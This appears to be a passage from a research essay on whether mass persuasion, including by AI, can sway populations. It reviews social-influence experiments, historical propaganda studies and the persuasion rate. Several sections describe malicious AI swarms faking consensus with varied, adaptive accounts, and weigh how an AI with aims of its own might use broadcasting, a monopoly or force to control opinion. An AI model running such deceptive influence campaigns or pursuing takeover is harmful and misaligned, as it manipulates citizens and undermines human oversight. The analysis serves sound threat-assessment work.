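To study popularity, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They randomly assigned 14,341 visitors either to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

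When download counts were visible, the most popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than in the independent group, and the effect was stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity. Success also became harder to predict. The best songs, as judged by the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th in the independent group came first in one world and 40th in another.

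This is a problem for an operator who tests messages on isolated respondents and then releases the winner among people who influence each other. The test measures something like a song's quality in the independent group, which only partly determines its later success. To measure the effect of social influence, the operator would have to release each message in many separate communities, which takes as many resources as testing on whole broadcast regions. Even then, the next community could respond differently by chance.

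An operator who controls the popularity counts seems to have a better chance of swaying a crowd. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, secretly inverted the song rankings partway through a similar experiment, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, because new visitors downloaded songs that seemed popular. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because they kept finding poor ones at the top of the rankings.

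Small falsehoods about popularity also influence people outside the laboratory. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly gave some new comments on a news website one fake positive vote. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to vote for these comments, and their final ratings were 25 per cent higher on average. Fake negative votes had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected them. Both experiments concern choices with little at stake, and people who pick a song because it is popular may still refuse to switch political parties for that reason.

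### From the media to friends

Much of what people learn from the media reaches them through somebody they know. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues noticed this during the 1940 American presidential campaign, when they repeatedly interviewed 600 voters in one Ohio county. The voters mentioned political conversations as an influence more often than radio or print. The researchers proposed that ideas flow from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to everyone else. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld popularized this idea, known as the two-step flow, in *Personal Influence* (1955).

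In *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits* (LessWrong, 2023), trevor argues that the main purpose of propaganda is to create "human conduits", people who take in a message and repeat it to their friends. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to count each listener as one point won or lost. The friends trust the message more than they would a broadcast, and each conduit naturally adapts it to the person they are talking to. The cleverest conduits also improve the message, and a popular cause attracts more of them. Even a fixed message can therefore gain some of the advantages of conversation if listeners discuss it with others.

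He gives no measurements, but an experiment on Facebook supports part of the argument. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, showed users a reminder to vote on the day of the 2010 American congressional elections. A plain reminder had no detectable effect on turnout. A reminder that also showed pictures of friends who had voted raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points. They estimated that the reminders brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends, with close friends accounting for the spread. Both effects were small for 61 million people, and most people already approve of voting.

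How much conduits add depends on how many people each of them convinces. Call that number R. If a broadcast convinces 1,000 people directly and R is below 1, the total is:

total convinced = 1,000 ÷ (1 − R)

With R at 0.2 the total is 1,250, and with R at 0.8 it is 5,000. If R is above 1, the message spreads by itself until there is no one left to convince. Real messages usually seem to have an R far below 1. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) studied seven kinds of online sharing and found that the great majority of chains ended with the person who started them or one step later. False messages may spread even less if people are as reluctant to pass them on as Costello and colleagues' participants seemed to be.

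In simulations reported in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007), influential people were only modestly more likely than others to start a large cascade. Large cascades depended mostly on whether there were enough easily influenced people to pass them on. An operator trying to raise R by recruiting the most influential people might therefore gain only a modest advantage. People who pass the message on also make it harder to control, because they may change the request when they adapt it for their friends.

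### Manufactured consensus

If people look to the majority for guidance, an operator could try to fake a majority. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, warns that groups of AI-controlled accounts could do this. Bostrom is among the 22 authors. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts were easy to detect because they mostly repeated the same text.

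Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI-run accounts to create a "synthetic consensus". The accounts would join many unrelated communities, learn how their members talk, and promote the same idea in each, so that it seemed to have wide support. Readers would mistake the posts for many independent judgements, though they all came from one source. The accounts could also test variants of a message on the people they talked to and share the most effective ones with the rest of the swarm. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and moderated, and note that people may respond by relying more on verified sources.

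Experiments on social conventions suggest how large a fake faction would need to be. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, let groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a pictured face, then planted participants who insisted on another name. The rest of the group usually switched once the planted participants made up about a quarter of the total. A swarm could easily supply a quarter of the voices in a small online forum, but not in a country. The participants also had no reason to care which name won, whereas they would care about a political question.

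The bot networks researchers have observed so far are much cruder than a swarm. *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (Salon, 2026), written by a member of the team behind the *Science* paper, describes a network of over a thousand Twitter bots that the writer helped uncover in 2023. The bots promoted cryptocurrency scams and talked to one another so that the site's algorithm would show their posts to more people. The researchers found them because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals to write harmful content. In July 2024, the American Justice Department said it had disrupted a Russia-linked network of 968 accounts that used AI to impersonate Americans (Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*).

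In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed known influence operations for Graphika, a company that investigates them. AI had made the operations faster and larger, but much of the output was poor, with broken text, stiff artificial presenters and, in some articles, prompts left in by mistake. Judging by visible engagement, the operations reached few real people. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a far more sophisticated system that profiles individuals and writes messages tailored to them, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign in action. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) likewise found that a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres had not spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

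This evidence is biased because investigators catch the clumsiest operations first. Engagement is also a poor measure of belief. However, the Russian Internet Research Agency's much-studied 2016 Twitter campaign, which was run by people, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues report in *Science* that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. They think AI could overcome the limits of cost and speed that held such campaigns back.

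An October 2026 follow-up, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are at work on a large scale. It describes four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write or translate their messages.
2. People direct a set of invented personas.
3. AI agents adjust the messages and targets themselves, with less supervision.
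4. The agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

The operations Graphika reviewed seem to belong on the first two levels. According to the follow-up, the most immediate danger is likely to come from mixed campaigns, in which AI supplies volume and variety while people contribute local knowledge, real accounts and credibility.

*IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulates whole campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and records how the simulated population's beliefs change. The simulation can help researchers learn what a coordinated campaign looks like, but it can't show how much real people's beliefs would change, because the simulated beliefs follow rules in the software.

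Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI did not solve the main problem for covert campaigns, which was getting their content in front of people in a credible way. An operator with a national broadcaster has already solved that problem. It could fake a consensus without bots by reading out invented letters, choosing which callers go on air or reporting a slanted poll. Listeners would hear what falsely seemed to be the majority view and know that everyone else had heard it too, which even a very large swarm of separate accounts could hardly achieve.

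An operator without a station might still reach radio listeners indirectly. About 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most common source of news in a survey of 38 African countries. But according to the follow-up on Africa, the people who are online include many journalists, politicians and religious leaders, whose posts feed radio talk shows. If a false consensus deceived them, the shows could spread it to listeners who had never been online, with no clue that machines had produced it. Those listeners might never hear a correction posted online.

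If people learn that many online voices are fake, they may stop trusting strangers altogether. Kevin Leyton-Brown, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, said in UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026) that this could give celebrities more influence and make it harder for grassroots messages to get through. It could also give more influence to any newspaper or station that people already trusted, including one that an operator had quietly taken over.

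## What control of presses and broadcasting has done in the past

Governments, parties and companies have often controlled a press or station that people trusted. Most had no AI to write or test their messages, but records of votes, party membership and crimes let researchers estimate the effects of some of their campaigns. These records show what people did after weeks or years of exposure, which survey experiments seldom measure.

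### The persuasion rate

The effect of a broadcast on an election depends on how many people heard it and how many of them it still had to convince, as well as on how persuasive it was. To compare campaigns that differ in all three, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use the persuasion rate. This is the share of people reached by a message, among those not already convinced, who change their behaviour because of it:

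persuasion rate = difference in behaviour ÷ difference in exposure ÷ share not already convinced

Suppose 43 per cent of people vote for a party in towns that receive its radio station, and 40 per cent do in similar towns that don't. Half the people in the towns with reception listen, and nobody elsewhere does. Without the station, 60 per cent would not have voted for the party. The persuasion rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.10. The station persuaded one in ten of the listeners who would not otherwise have voted for the party, although it raised the party's share of the vote by only 3 points.

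A message can persuade a large share of the people it could have persuaded and still barely change the overall result. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by 1 percentage point. If only a tenth of voters received a letter and 80 per cent would have voted anyway, the letters persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

The persuasion rate also depends on whether a message attacks a party or promotes it. Suppose half the country listens to a broadcast and a quarter of voters would otherwise support the party. If the broadcast lowers the party's support by 4 points, its persuasion rate is 32 per cent, because only that quarter could abandon the party. If it raises support by 4 points, the rate is 11 per cent, because the other three-quarters could switch to the party.

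*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula for the persuasion rate often overstates it. One possible reason is that researchers usually know how many people in a whole town were unconvinced, but not how many of the listeners were. If listeners were less convinced than their neighbours to begin with, the formula divides by too small a number.

Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, distinguish a forward rate of persuasion from a backward rate. The forward rate is the share of people persuaded by a message among those who would not have acted without it. The backward rate is the share of people who would not have acted without the message among those who received it and acted. The two rates can differ greatly when the act is rare. If 1 listener in 100 would join a party anyway and a station persuades 1 per cent of the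 rest, the forward rate is 1 per cent and the backward rate is about 50 per cent.

### Accidents of reception

Researchers cannot run randomized experiments on past audiences, such as Germans in 1933, but accidents of geography and business sometimes come close to random assignment. For example, a hill may block a transmitter's signal to one village but not to the next. If the hill does not otherwise affect how the villagers behave, comparing the two villages is a natural experiment.

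To find such cases, researchers use software that radio engineers developed to predict reception. It calculates the signal strength at each place from the transmitter's position, height and power and the shape of the land in between. They then compare places with strong and weak signals, after adjusting for differences such as population, wealth and earlier votes. For cable television, they can compare towns where companies added a channel early with towns where they added it years later.

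The comparison fails if reception is correlated with something else that affects opinion. For example, owners put transmitters near big cities, where people also have more newspapers. One way to check for this is to test whether a station's signal is correlated with votes cast before it broadcast any politics, which the broadcasts could not have affected. Another weakness is that the software predicts only who could listen, and researchers often have to guess how many did.

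### Print

The Protestant Reformation is the best-known case of print changing what a population believed. After 1517, printers in German towns produced huge numbers of cheap pamphlets by Martin Luther and his allies, and much of northern Europe left the Catholic Church within a few decades. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

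Early printers went where they could sell books, so cities with presses tended to be large and rich, and such cities might have turned Protestant anyway. To account for this, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg set up his press. Printing spread from Mainz, so distance predicts which cities had presses early. The method works only if distance from Mainz had no other influence on religion. That is hard to be sure of, because cities near Mainz also lay in the Holy Roman Empire, where many princes and town councils could defy the Pope. These rulers usually decided a city's official religion, so the 29 points reflect governments' choices as well as residents' beliefs.

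Dittmar and Seabold (2015) found in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* that, during the Reformation, Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers competed. They used printers' deaths as a source of accidental changes in competition. The Reformation is therefore poor evidence of what one owner of all the presses could do. Many printers chose to print Luther because his pamphlets sold, and the Church had nothing close to a monopoly with which to stop them.

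Evidence on newspapers is mixed. Research summarised by DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that American newspapers between 1868 and 1940 raised turnout but had no significant effect on the Republican share of the vote, even when they were openly partisan. In an experiment before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia, researchers gave households free subscriptions to either the *Washington Post* or the more conservative *Washington Times*. Based on voters' own reports, the *Post* had a persuasion rate of 20 per cent for voting Democratic. Readers of the *Times* also seemed to move towards the Democrat, though that change could have been chance. Neither paper had a clear effect on most other measures.

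A study of newspaper endorsements suggests that readers allow for a paper's known bias. Endorsements influenced readers when a newspaper supported a party it usually opposed, but had no significant effect when it supported the party it usually favoured. An operator who secretly took over a respected newspaper could exploit this once or twice, until readers learned to expect its new bias.

The same survey reports that in the 1920s, a card reminding people to register to vote raised registration from 33 to 42 per cent, a persuasion rate of about 13 per cent. It puts the rate for cards mailed in New Haven in 1998 to encourage voting at only 1 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent for visits with the same message. Mass printing can cheaply supply cards for everyone, but not the visits that were more effective in New Haven.

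### German radio before and after 1933

German radio changed its political line twice in four years, so researchers can compare the same places before and after each change. Radio avoided politics until 1929, when the government began to use it against extremists and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took control of radio. In the five weeks before the March election, Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times, and every party outside his coalition lost access.

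Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared election results in over 900 districts with the strength of the radio signal. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 per cent, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933 instead of 43.9 per cent. The estimated 2.9 points the Nazis gained from radio in March 1933 were about a quarter of their gain since the previous November.

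Assuming four voters listened to each registered radio, the persuasion rate was 36.8 per cent for the government's message against extremists in 1930 and 9.8 per cent for the Nazis' appeal for votes in 1933. Part of the gap may come from how the rate is calculated, because the government needed to dissuade only people who would otherwise have voted for extremists. People could also follow the government's message by not voting. The Nazis had less time, and they aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

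Germany was too flat for hills alone to separate areas with good reception from areas with bad, so the estimates also rely on distance from transmitters. Adena and colleagues therefore had to adjust for population, distance from cities and earlier votes. Reassuringly, signal strength was unrelated to Nazi votes in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. The election figures compare the real result with an estimate for a Germany without radio, extrapolated from differences between districts.

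Radio seems to have been more important for recruiting party members. Adena and colleagues attribute 58 per cent of the people who joined the party in the first months of Nazi broadcasting to the radio. That is a share of the people who joined, and few people did, so the radio may have persuaded only a small share of its listeners to join.

Later broadcasts were more openly anti-Semitic, and their effects depended on the audience. On average, a one-standard-deviation improvement in signal was associated with 21 per cent more deportations of Jews before 1942, which often began with a denunciation by neighbours, and 22 per cent more anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The effects were roughly three times as large in cities that had carried out pogroms during the Black Death in the fourteenth century.

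In cities that had a Jewish community at the time of the Black Death but no pogrom, the broadcasts backfired, and the same improvement in signal was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the claims about Jews were false thought worse of the regime for making them, and some may have become more willing to hide Jews. The declines also imply that the broadcasts changed minds and did more than announce that persecution would go unpunished, because such an announcement would not have made anyone less willing to take part.

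### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government organised the murder of at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station with close ties to the organisers, had been on the air since July 1993. It called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them and made it clear that killers would go unpunished. Radio was the only source of news for most people.

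Rwanda's very hilly terrain suits the method better than Germany's plains. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) predicted reception of the radio station RTLM in 1,065 villages and compared neighbouring villages within the same district. He measured participation in the genocide by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. Villages with full reception had 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than villages with none. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, 10 per cent of the total, to the station.

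Much of the effect of RTLM's broadcasts reached people who could not hear them. Militia violence rose in a village when villages within ten kilometres had reception. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about 16,000 people took part in militia violence because of reception in neighbouring villages, and 6,000 because of reception in their own. Together they make up nearly 30 per cent of everyone prosecuted for militia violence. He found no such spread in attacks by individuals outside organised groups. This fits interviews in which perpetrators described a few local leaders who listened to RTLM and then recruited people face to face. Each listener can therefore lead many others to take part when an organisation is ready to recruit them.

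Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of killing. Where more Tutsis died, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone, which would make the station's effect look too small. If reception made people more likely to be accused for reasons other than taking part in the killing, the effect would look too large. As a check, Yanagizawa-Drott examined reception of the government's much less extreme Radio Rwanda and found no effect on prosecutions. But he had no records of who listened to RTLM, and only about a third of households owned a radio.

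The political scientist Scott Straus disputes the popular belief that RTLM was the main reason ordinary Rwandans took part. In his view, the station coordinated leaders, set off some attacks and reinforced the link between violence and authority. A later version of his argument, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), describes the effects as marginal and conditional. This conflicts less than it seems to with the estimate that RTLM caused a tenth of the participation in the genocide. An effect of that size is a terrible harm, but it also means that nine-tenths of the perpetrators would have taken part without the station.

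RTLM's broadcasts also carried a threat. Militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the massacres, so listeners had good reason to believe that refusing to take part was dangerous. The study can't distinguish people whom the station taught to hate from people whom it frightened or tempted with the chance to loot.

### Television in Russia and the United States

During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the government controlled or influenced every major television network except NTV, which supported the opposition. About three-quarters of the population could receive NTV, and which areas had a signal was largely a matter of chance. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) estimated that access to NTV reduced the government party's vote share by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points,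 and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

According to Adena and colleagues, these results imply a persuasion rate of 65 per cent for the message not to vote for the government party. DellaVigna and Gentzkow, using an earlier version of the study, give 10.2 per cent for the message to support the opposition. As in Germany, it was much easier to turn people against one party than to win them over to another. The government party was also new, and many voters knew little about it. The earlier version of the study found the largest effects among people with little political knowledge and few other sources of news.

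Fox News, a conservative American channel, started in 1996 and reached different towns at different times as cable companies added it. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* (2007) used voting records from 9,256 towns. The Republican share of the presidential vote in 2000 was about half a point higher where the channel was available. Only a small share of people in those towns watched the channel because it had become available, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate much higher, at 11.6 per cent.

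*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used channel numbers to estimate how Fox News affected voting. Viewers watch more of a channel with a low number, and Fox's number varied from town to town for reasons that seem unrelated to politics. Watching an extra two and a half minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share by about 0.3 points. The paper also modeled how viewers choose channels and how channels change viewers' politics. In that model, the Republican share would have been about half a point lower without Fox News in 2000 and more than 6 points lower in 2008. The larger figure rests on more assumptions, but it suggests how much a channel could sway votes as its audience grows over several elections.

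In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers 15 dollars an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of CNN, a rival channel that was highly critical of President Trump (*The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes*, 2022). After a month, these viewers knew more about subjects that Fox had covered little, such as the long-term effects of Covid-19. They were also more favourable to voting by post and less likely to believe extreme claims about the Democrats. Two months later, the viewers had largely gone back to Fox and most of the changes had faded.

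This experiment was randomised, so it avoids the doubts about terrain and cable. The viewers' opinions shifted even though they had chosen a channel with the opposite slant. This shows that hostile audiences can sometimes be persuaded, although these viewers were paid to keep watching.

Broadcasting can also change politics without persuading anyone. In the 1950s, television arrived in some American counties before others, and turnout in congressional elections fell by about 2 percentage points per decade where people had it, apparently because viewers gave up local newspapers and knew less about local politics. So an operator who wanted a passive public might do better with entertainment than with propaganda.

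### Speeches, open access and a famous panic

Hitler's speeches suggest that skill with words is not enough to sway a population, since even his enemies thought him an exceptional speaker. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) compared how the vote changed in places near his public appearances and in similar places further away. Across five elections before the dictatorship, the speeches had a negligible effect on Nazi support. The exception was the second round of the 1932 presidential election, which followed a very short, intense and one-sided campaign.

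The comparison would miss any effect that reached the whole country equally, such as one spread by newspaper reports of the speeches. It still contrasts with March 1933, when Hitler reached people at home by radio and his opponents could not answer him on air. His speeches in person mainly reached people who had chosen to come, many of them already supporters.

For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free software that bypassed China's internet censorship and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Access alone had no effect on how much politically sensitive news the students read, because hardly any of them looked for it. When the researchers also encouraged students with quizzes and rewards for a few months, many began to read foreign news and continued after the rewards stopped. Their knowledge, beliefs and political attitudes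 changed considerably, but they passed on little of what they learned to their roommates.

A censor can therefore keep control even when some uncensored news is available. A rival newspaper that anyone could read is little threat if nobody is curious enough to open it. It becomes a threat once people have a reason to look, which could be a scandal or a shortage that the official station refused to mention.

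The mass panic over Orson Welles's radio adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, the most famous example of radio's power over a crowd, is largely a myth. The American network CBS broadcast the play, which took the form of news bulletins about an invasion from Mars, on 30 October 1938, and newspapers reported mass panic across the country. The psychologist Hadley Cantril, in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), estimated that six million people heard the broadcast and more than a million of them were frightened.

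Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic*, point out that a ratings survey of 5,000 households on the night of the broadcast found only 2 per cent listening to it. Cantril's figures came from polls taken weeks after the sensational headlines, and he had picked most of his interviewees because the play had upset them. Newspapers were losing advertising to radio, so they had a motive to make radio look dangerous. Some listeners were frightened, including some who thought the invaders were Germans. But a single convincing broadcast did not cause a national panic, and anyone with doubts could turn the dial and hear normal programmes on other stations.

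### Four conditions

Four conditions recur in explanations of why some campaigns succeeded: a monopoly on the medium, an audience already inclined to agree, long exposure to the message, and the use or threat of force to back it up.

| Case | Monopoly | Audience | Exposure | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German government radio, 1930 | Radio only | Mixed | About a year | Little | Nazi vote 4.1 points lower |
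| Nazi radio, March 1933 | Radio only | A third already voted Nazi | Five weeks | Arrests and terror | Nazi vote 2.9 points higher |
| RTLM, 1994 | Nearly, for news | Divided | About a year | Army and militias | About 10 per cent of perpetrators |
| NTV, 1999 | None | Many undecided | Months | None | Government vote 8.9 points lower |
| Fox News, 2000 | None | Leaned towards it | Up to four years | None | Republican vote about half a point higher |
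| Fox viewers paid to watch CNN | None | Opposed | One month | None | Changes that mostly faded |

The table can't be used to rank the four conditions, because its results are in different units and come from different methods. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a regime that can close rival newspapers usually has police as well. Comparisons within a single country are more informative.

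No single condition was necessary for an effect. NTV had no monopoly, and its influence probably came from telling viewers what the other networks left out. For a government trying to control opinion, this is the strongest argument for a complete monopoly, since one independent network can undo much of the others' influence. The German results also support this argument, because whoever controlled the radio gained, and five weeks of Nazi broadcasts cancelled much of what the government had achieved in the previous four years.

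There is better evidence that the audience's existing views matter. In Germany, the same broadcasts had opposite effects in different cities. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues similarly found in the 1940s that months of political messages left most voters more convinced of their original views, and that very few changed sides. Reinforcing existing hatred may therefore take little skill, and attacking a firmly held belief may strengthen it.

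Long exposure also wasn't needed for a change of a few points, but it probably matters for larger or more lasting changes. The CNN experiment suggests that people tend to return to their earlier views when the new message stops and the old one resumes. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, the effect of Fox News grew more than tenfold over eight more years, partly because its audience grew and it moved further to the right.

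Force mattered most where people had to do something dangerous or cruel. Voters can follow a broadcaster's advice in a private booth without risk, as they did with NTV. Joining a militia is dangerous, and RTLM's listeners knew that the army backed what they heard. Force can also make people obey without believing, so the number who took part does not show how many people a broadcast convinced.

### What skill with words could replace

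An AI's skill would be most useful with an unsympathetic audience. A broadcaster could test its messages in different regions before a national campaign and find out where an argument backfires. The Nazis broadcast the same hatred to cities that welcomed it and cities that it repelled. An operator with better tests might have found another argument for the repelled cities, or left the subject out of their programmes. But the AI-written messages that Bai and colleagues tested worked better on readers who already agreed, so good writing does not remove the problem of an unsympathetic audience.

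Skill could partly make up for short exposure. If testing produces a message with a larger initial effect, more of that effect remains after the same amount of fading. An AI could also reword the same argument every day, so listeners would tire of it more slowly. It would still need to hold the station long enough to broadcast these versions, and Fox News and RTLM had to earn their audiences' trust first.

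A powerful AI could not make up for the lack of a monopoly on presses and broadcasting. It might win more arguments against a rival station by writing better, but testing messages usually gains a few percentage points, while an independent network in Russia changed the government's vote by about nine. An AI could disguise a monopoly by running a hundred newspapers that seemed to disagree with one another, but somebody would first have to own or capture the newspapers.

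Broadcasting could not replace force either. RTLM's threats worked because soldiers and militias were carrying them out. If an AI without soldiers broadcast the same threats, some listeners would defy them, and others would see that nothing happened to those who did. A government that already has police and a national broadcaster can add the AI's writing to its broadcasts. An AI with aims of its own would first have to win over such a government, or the people who command its police.

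## Whether people overestimate their independence of thought

A broadcaster that can't use force needs people to accept its message willingly. Proponents of the scenario expect most people to accept it without realising that the opinion isn't their own. Psychologists have good evidence that people consider themselves harder to influence than other people. It is less clear how wrong they are about themselves, or whether the mistake makes them easier to sway.

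### The third-person effect

During the Second World War, Japanese planes dropped leaflets on an American unit of Black soldiers under white officers on Iwo Jima. The leaflets called the conflict a white man's war and urged the soldiers to surrender or desert. Commanders withdrew the unit the next day. A historian who studied the episode found no sign that the soldiers had been affected, but the leaflets had apparently alarmed the officers.

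The sociologist W. Phillips Davison heard this story around 1950 and later built a hypothesis on it. *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983) proposes that people expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves, and that they may act on this expectation. It supports this with several small experiments and some older surveys. As Monck recounts in *The Third Person Effect*, nearly four in five Americans said in 1945 that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitude towards Jews, but more than half thought it had changed other people's. The two answers don't strictly conflict, since the "other people" could be the remaining fifth.

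Later research has confirmed the gap. Paul, Salwen and Dupagne (2000) combined 32 studies and found a correlation of 0.50 between whether people were judging themselves or others and how much influence they reported, which is large for social psychology. Sun, Pan and Shen (2008) combined 106 studies and found a smaller gap that hardly depended on how researchers asked the question. When people think they should heed a message, such as health advice, the gap often reverses, and they say the message influences them more than it influences others.

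### What the gap can show

Suppose people say, on average, that a broadcast moved them by 2 points and moved others by 6. If they are a fair sample of the public, the two averages can't both be right, because each person who answers is also one of the "others". But the gap would be 4 points whatever the true effect was, so it doesn't show whether people underestimate the effect on themselves.

| True effect | Error about oneself | Error about others |
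|---|---|---|
| 2 points | None | 4 points too high |
| 4 points | 2 points too low | 2 points too high |
| 6 points | 4 points too low | None |

If the true effect is 2 points, people estimate their own change correctly and overestimate everyone else's. If it is 6 points, they are right about the public but underestimate their own change, as the scenario requires.

People who write about persuasion often pick one of these readings without evidence. The forum post about a world transformed by persuasion treats the gap as a failure to notice how one is influenced. Another forum post, *Some Tools For Optimizing Our Media Use*, defines the third-person effect as overestimating the media's influence on other people. Davison asked which reading was right and left the question open.

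Testing whether people overestimate their independence of thought requires measuring how much a message actually changes their opinions, and the early studies that did so disagreed. Gunther (1991) gave people a newspaper article critical of an American police chief, measured its effect against a control group, and asked readers how much it had changed their own and others' opinions. Their estimates for themselves were closer to the truth, and a second study he ran with Thorson found the same. Cohen and colleagues (1988) had found that estimates for others were closer. Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, point out that these studies measured perceived and actual change on different scales. A reader who answers "+2" when asked how much an article changed their opinion has not necessarily moved two points on the scale that measures the opinion.

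Douglas and Sutton therefore used the same questions throughout. In the first of their three experiments, psychology students in New Zealand rated six statements about gun control and guessed how their classmates would rate them. A week later, 65 of them read a text against gun control. They then rated the statements again, tried to recall what they had thought before reading, and estimated their classmates' views at both times. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 100, the students believed they had moved by about 1 point and their classmates by about 5.5. Over the three experiments, Douglas and Sutton found that people underestimated their own change and did not overestimate other people's.

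The underestimate comes from memory, as the definitions show:

actual change = current opinion − original opinion

perceived change = current opinion − remembered original opinion

Both lines use the same current opinion, so they can differ only if people misremember their starting opinion. The students recalled their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been, and people who don't remember disagreeing can't notice that they have changed their minds.

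This is the best direct evidence that people don't notice when they have been persuaded, but it is limited. The first experiment had no control group, so a week's news and conversation could have caused part of the change, though that would not explain the misremembering. There were also few students, and perhaps not many of them had thought about gun control. People probably remember their position better on a question they have argued about with their families for years.

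### Seeing conformity in everyone else

People also think they follow the crowd less than others do. In the first of five studies in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep* (Pronin, Berger and Molouki, 2007), Princeton students compared themselves with the average student on 16 kinds of social influence, such as the media's effect on political views. On average, they rated themselves slightly less susceptible. They were more inclined to deny an influence if it was undesirable or if it usually works without people noticing.

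Vanity alone doesn't explain why people think they are less influenced than others. In the second study, 40 students who owned an iPod rated how much social influence had led them to buy it. They rated themselves as less influenced than their peers even when the questionnaire had described such influence as a good thing that brings people together.

In an undergraduate thesis, *Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?*, Plowman (2020) repeated the experiment with 287 students and iPhones, and also tested the rival explanation that people judge any single person more generously than a group. Students again said that they conformed less than their peers (3.56 on a scale where 4 meant "the same"). Those who instead rated a close friend put the friend at 4.01, so the students saw only themselves as less conforming.

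Like the third-person effect, these comparisons don't show which judgement is wrong. Pronin and colleagues' third study is more informative because it measured how much people actually conformed. Forty-four students voted on 18 proposals about university life. Beside each proposal, they read whether a panel of fellow students supported it, but the panel's positions were assigned at random. Students agreed with the panel on an average of 10.55 proposals, compared with the 9 expected if it had no influence.

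Each student then saw a tally of their own votes beside the panel's, and another tally that supposedly belonged to a different participant but showed exactly as much agreement. They said that the panel had influenced the other participant more than it had influenced them. When they later tried to recall the tallies, they remembered agreeing with the panel 9.91 times, which was 0.64 too low, and the other participant agreeing 10.98 times, which was 0.43 too high. About 60 per cent of the gap between the two remembered figures therefore came from misjudging themselves, and the rest from misjudging the other participant.

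The same numbers also show that the students conformed little. Without the panel, each would have voted against its position about 9 times. The panel changed about 1.55 of those votes, a persuasion rate of 17 per cent, so a student who said the panel had influenced them only a little was roughly right.

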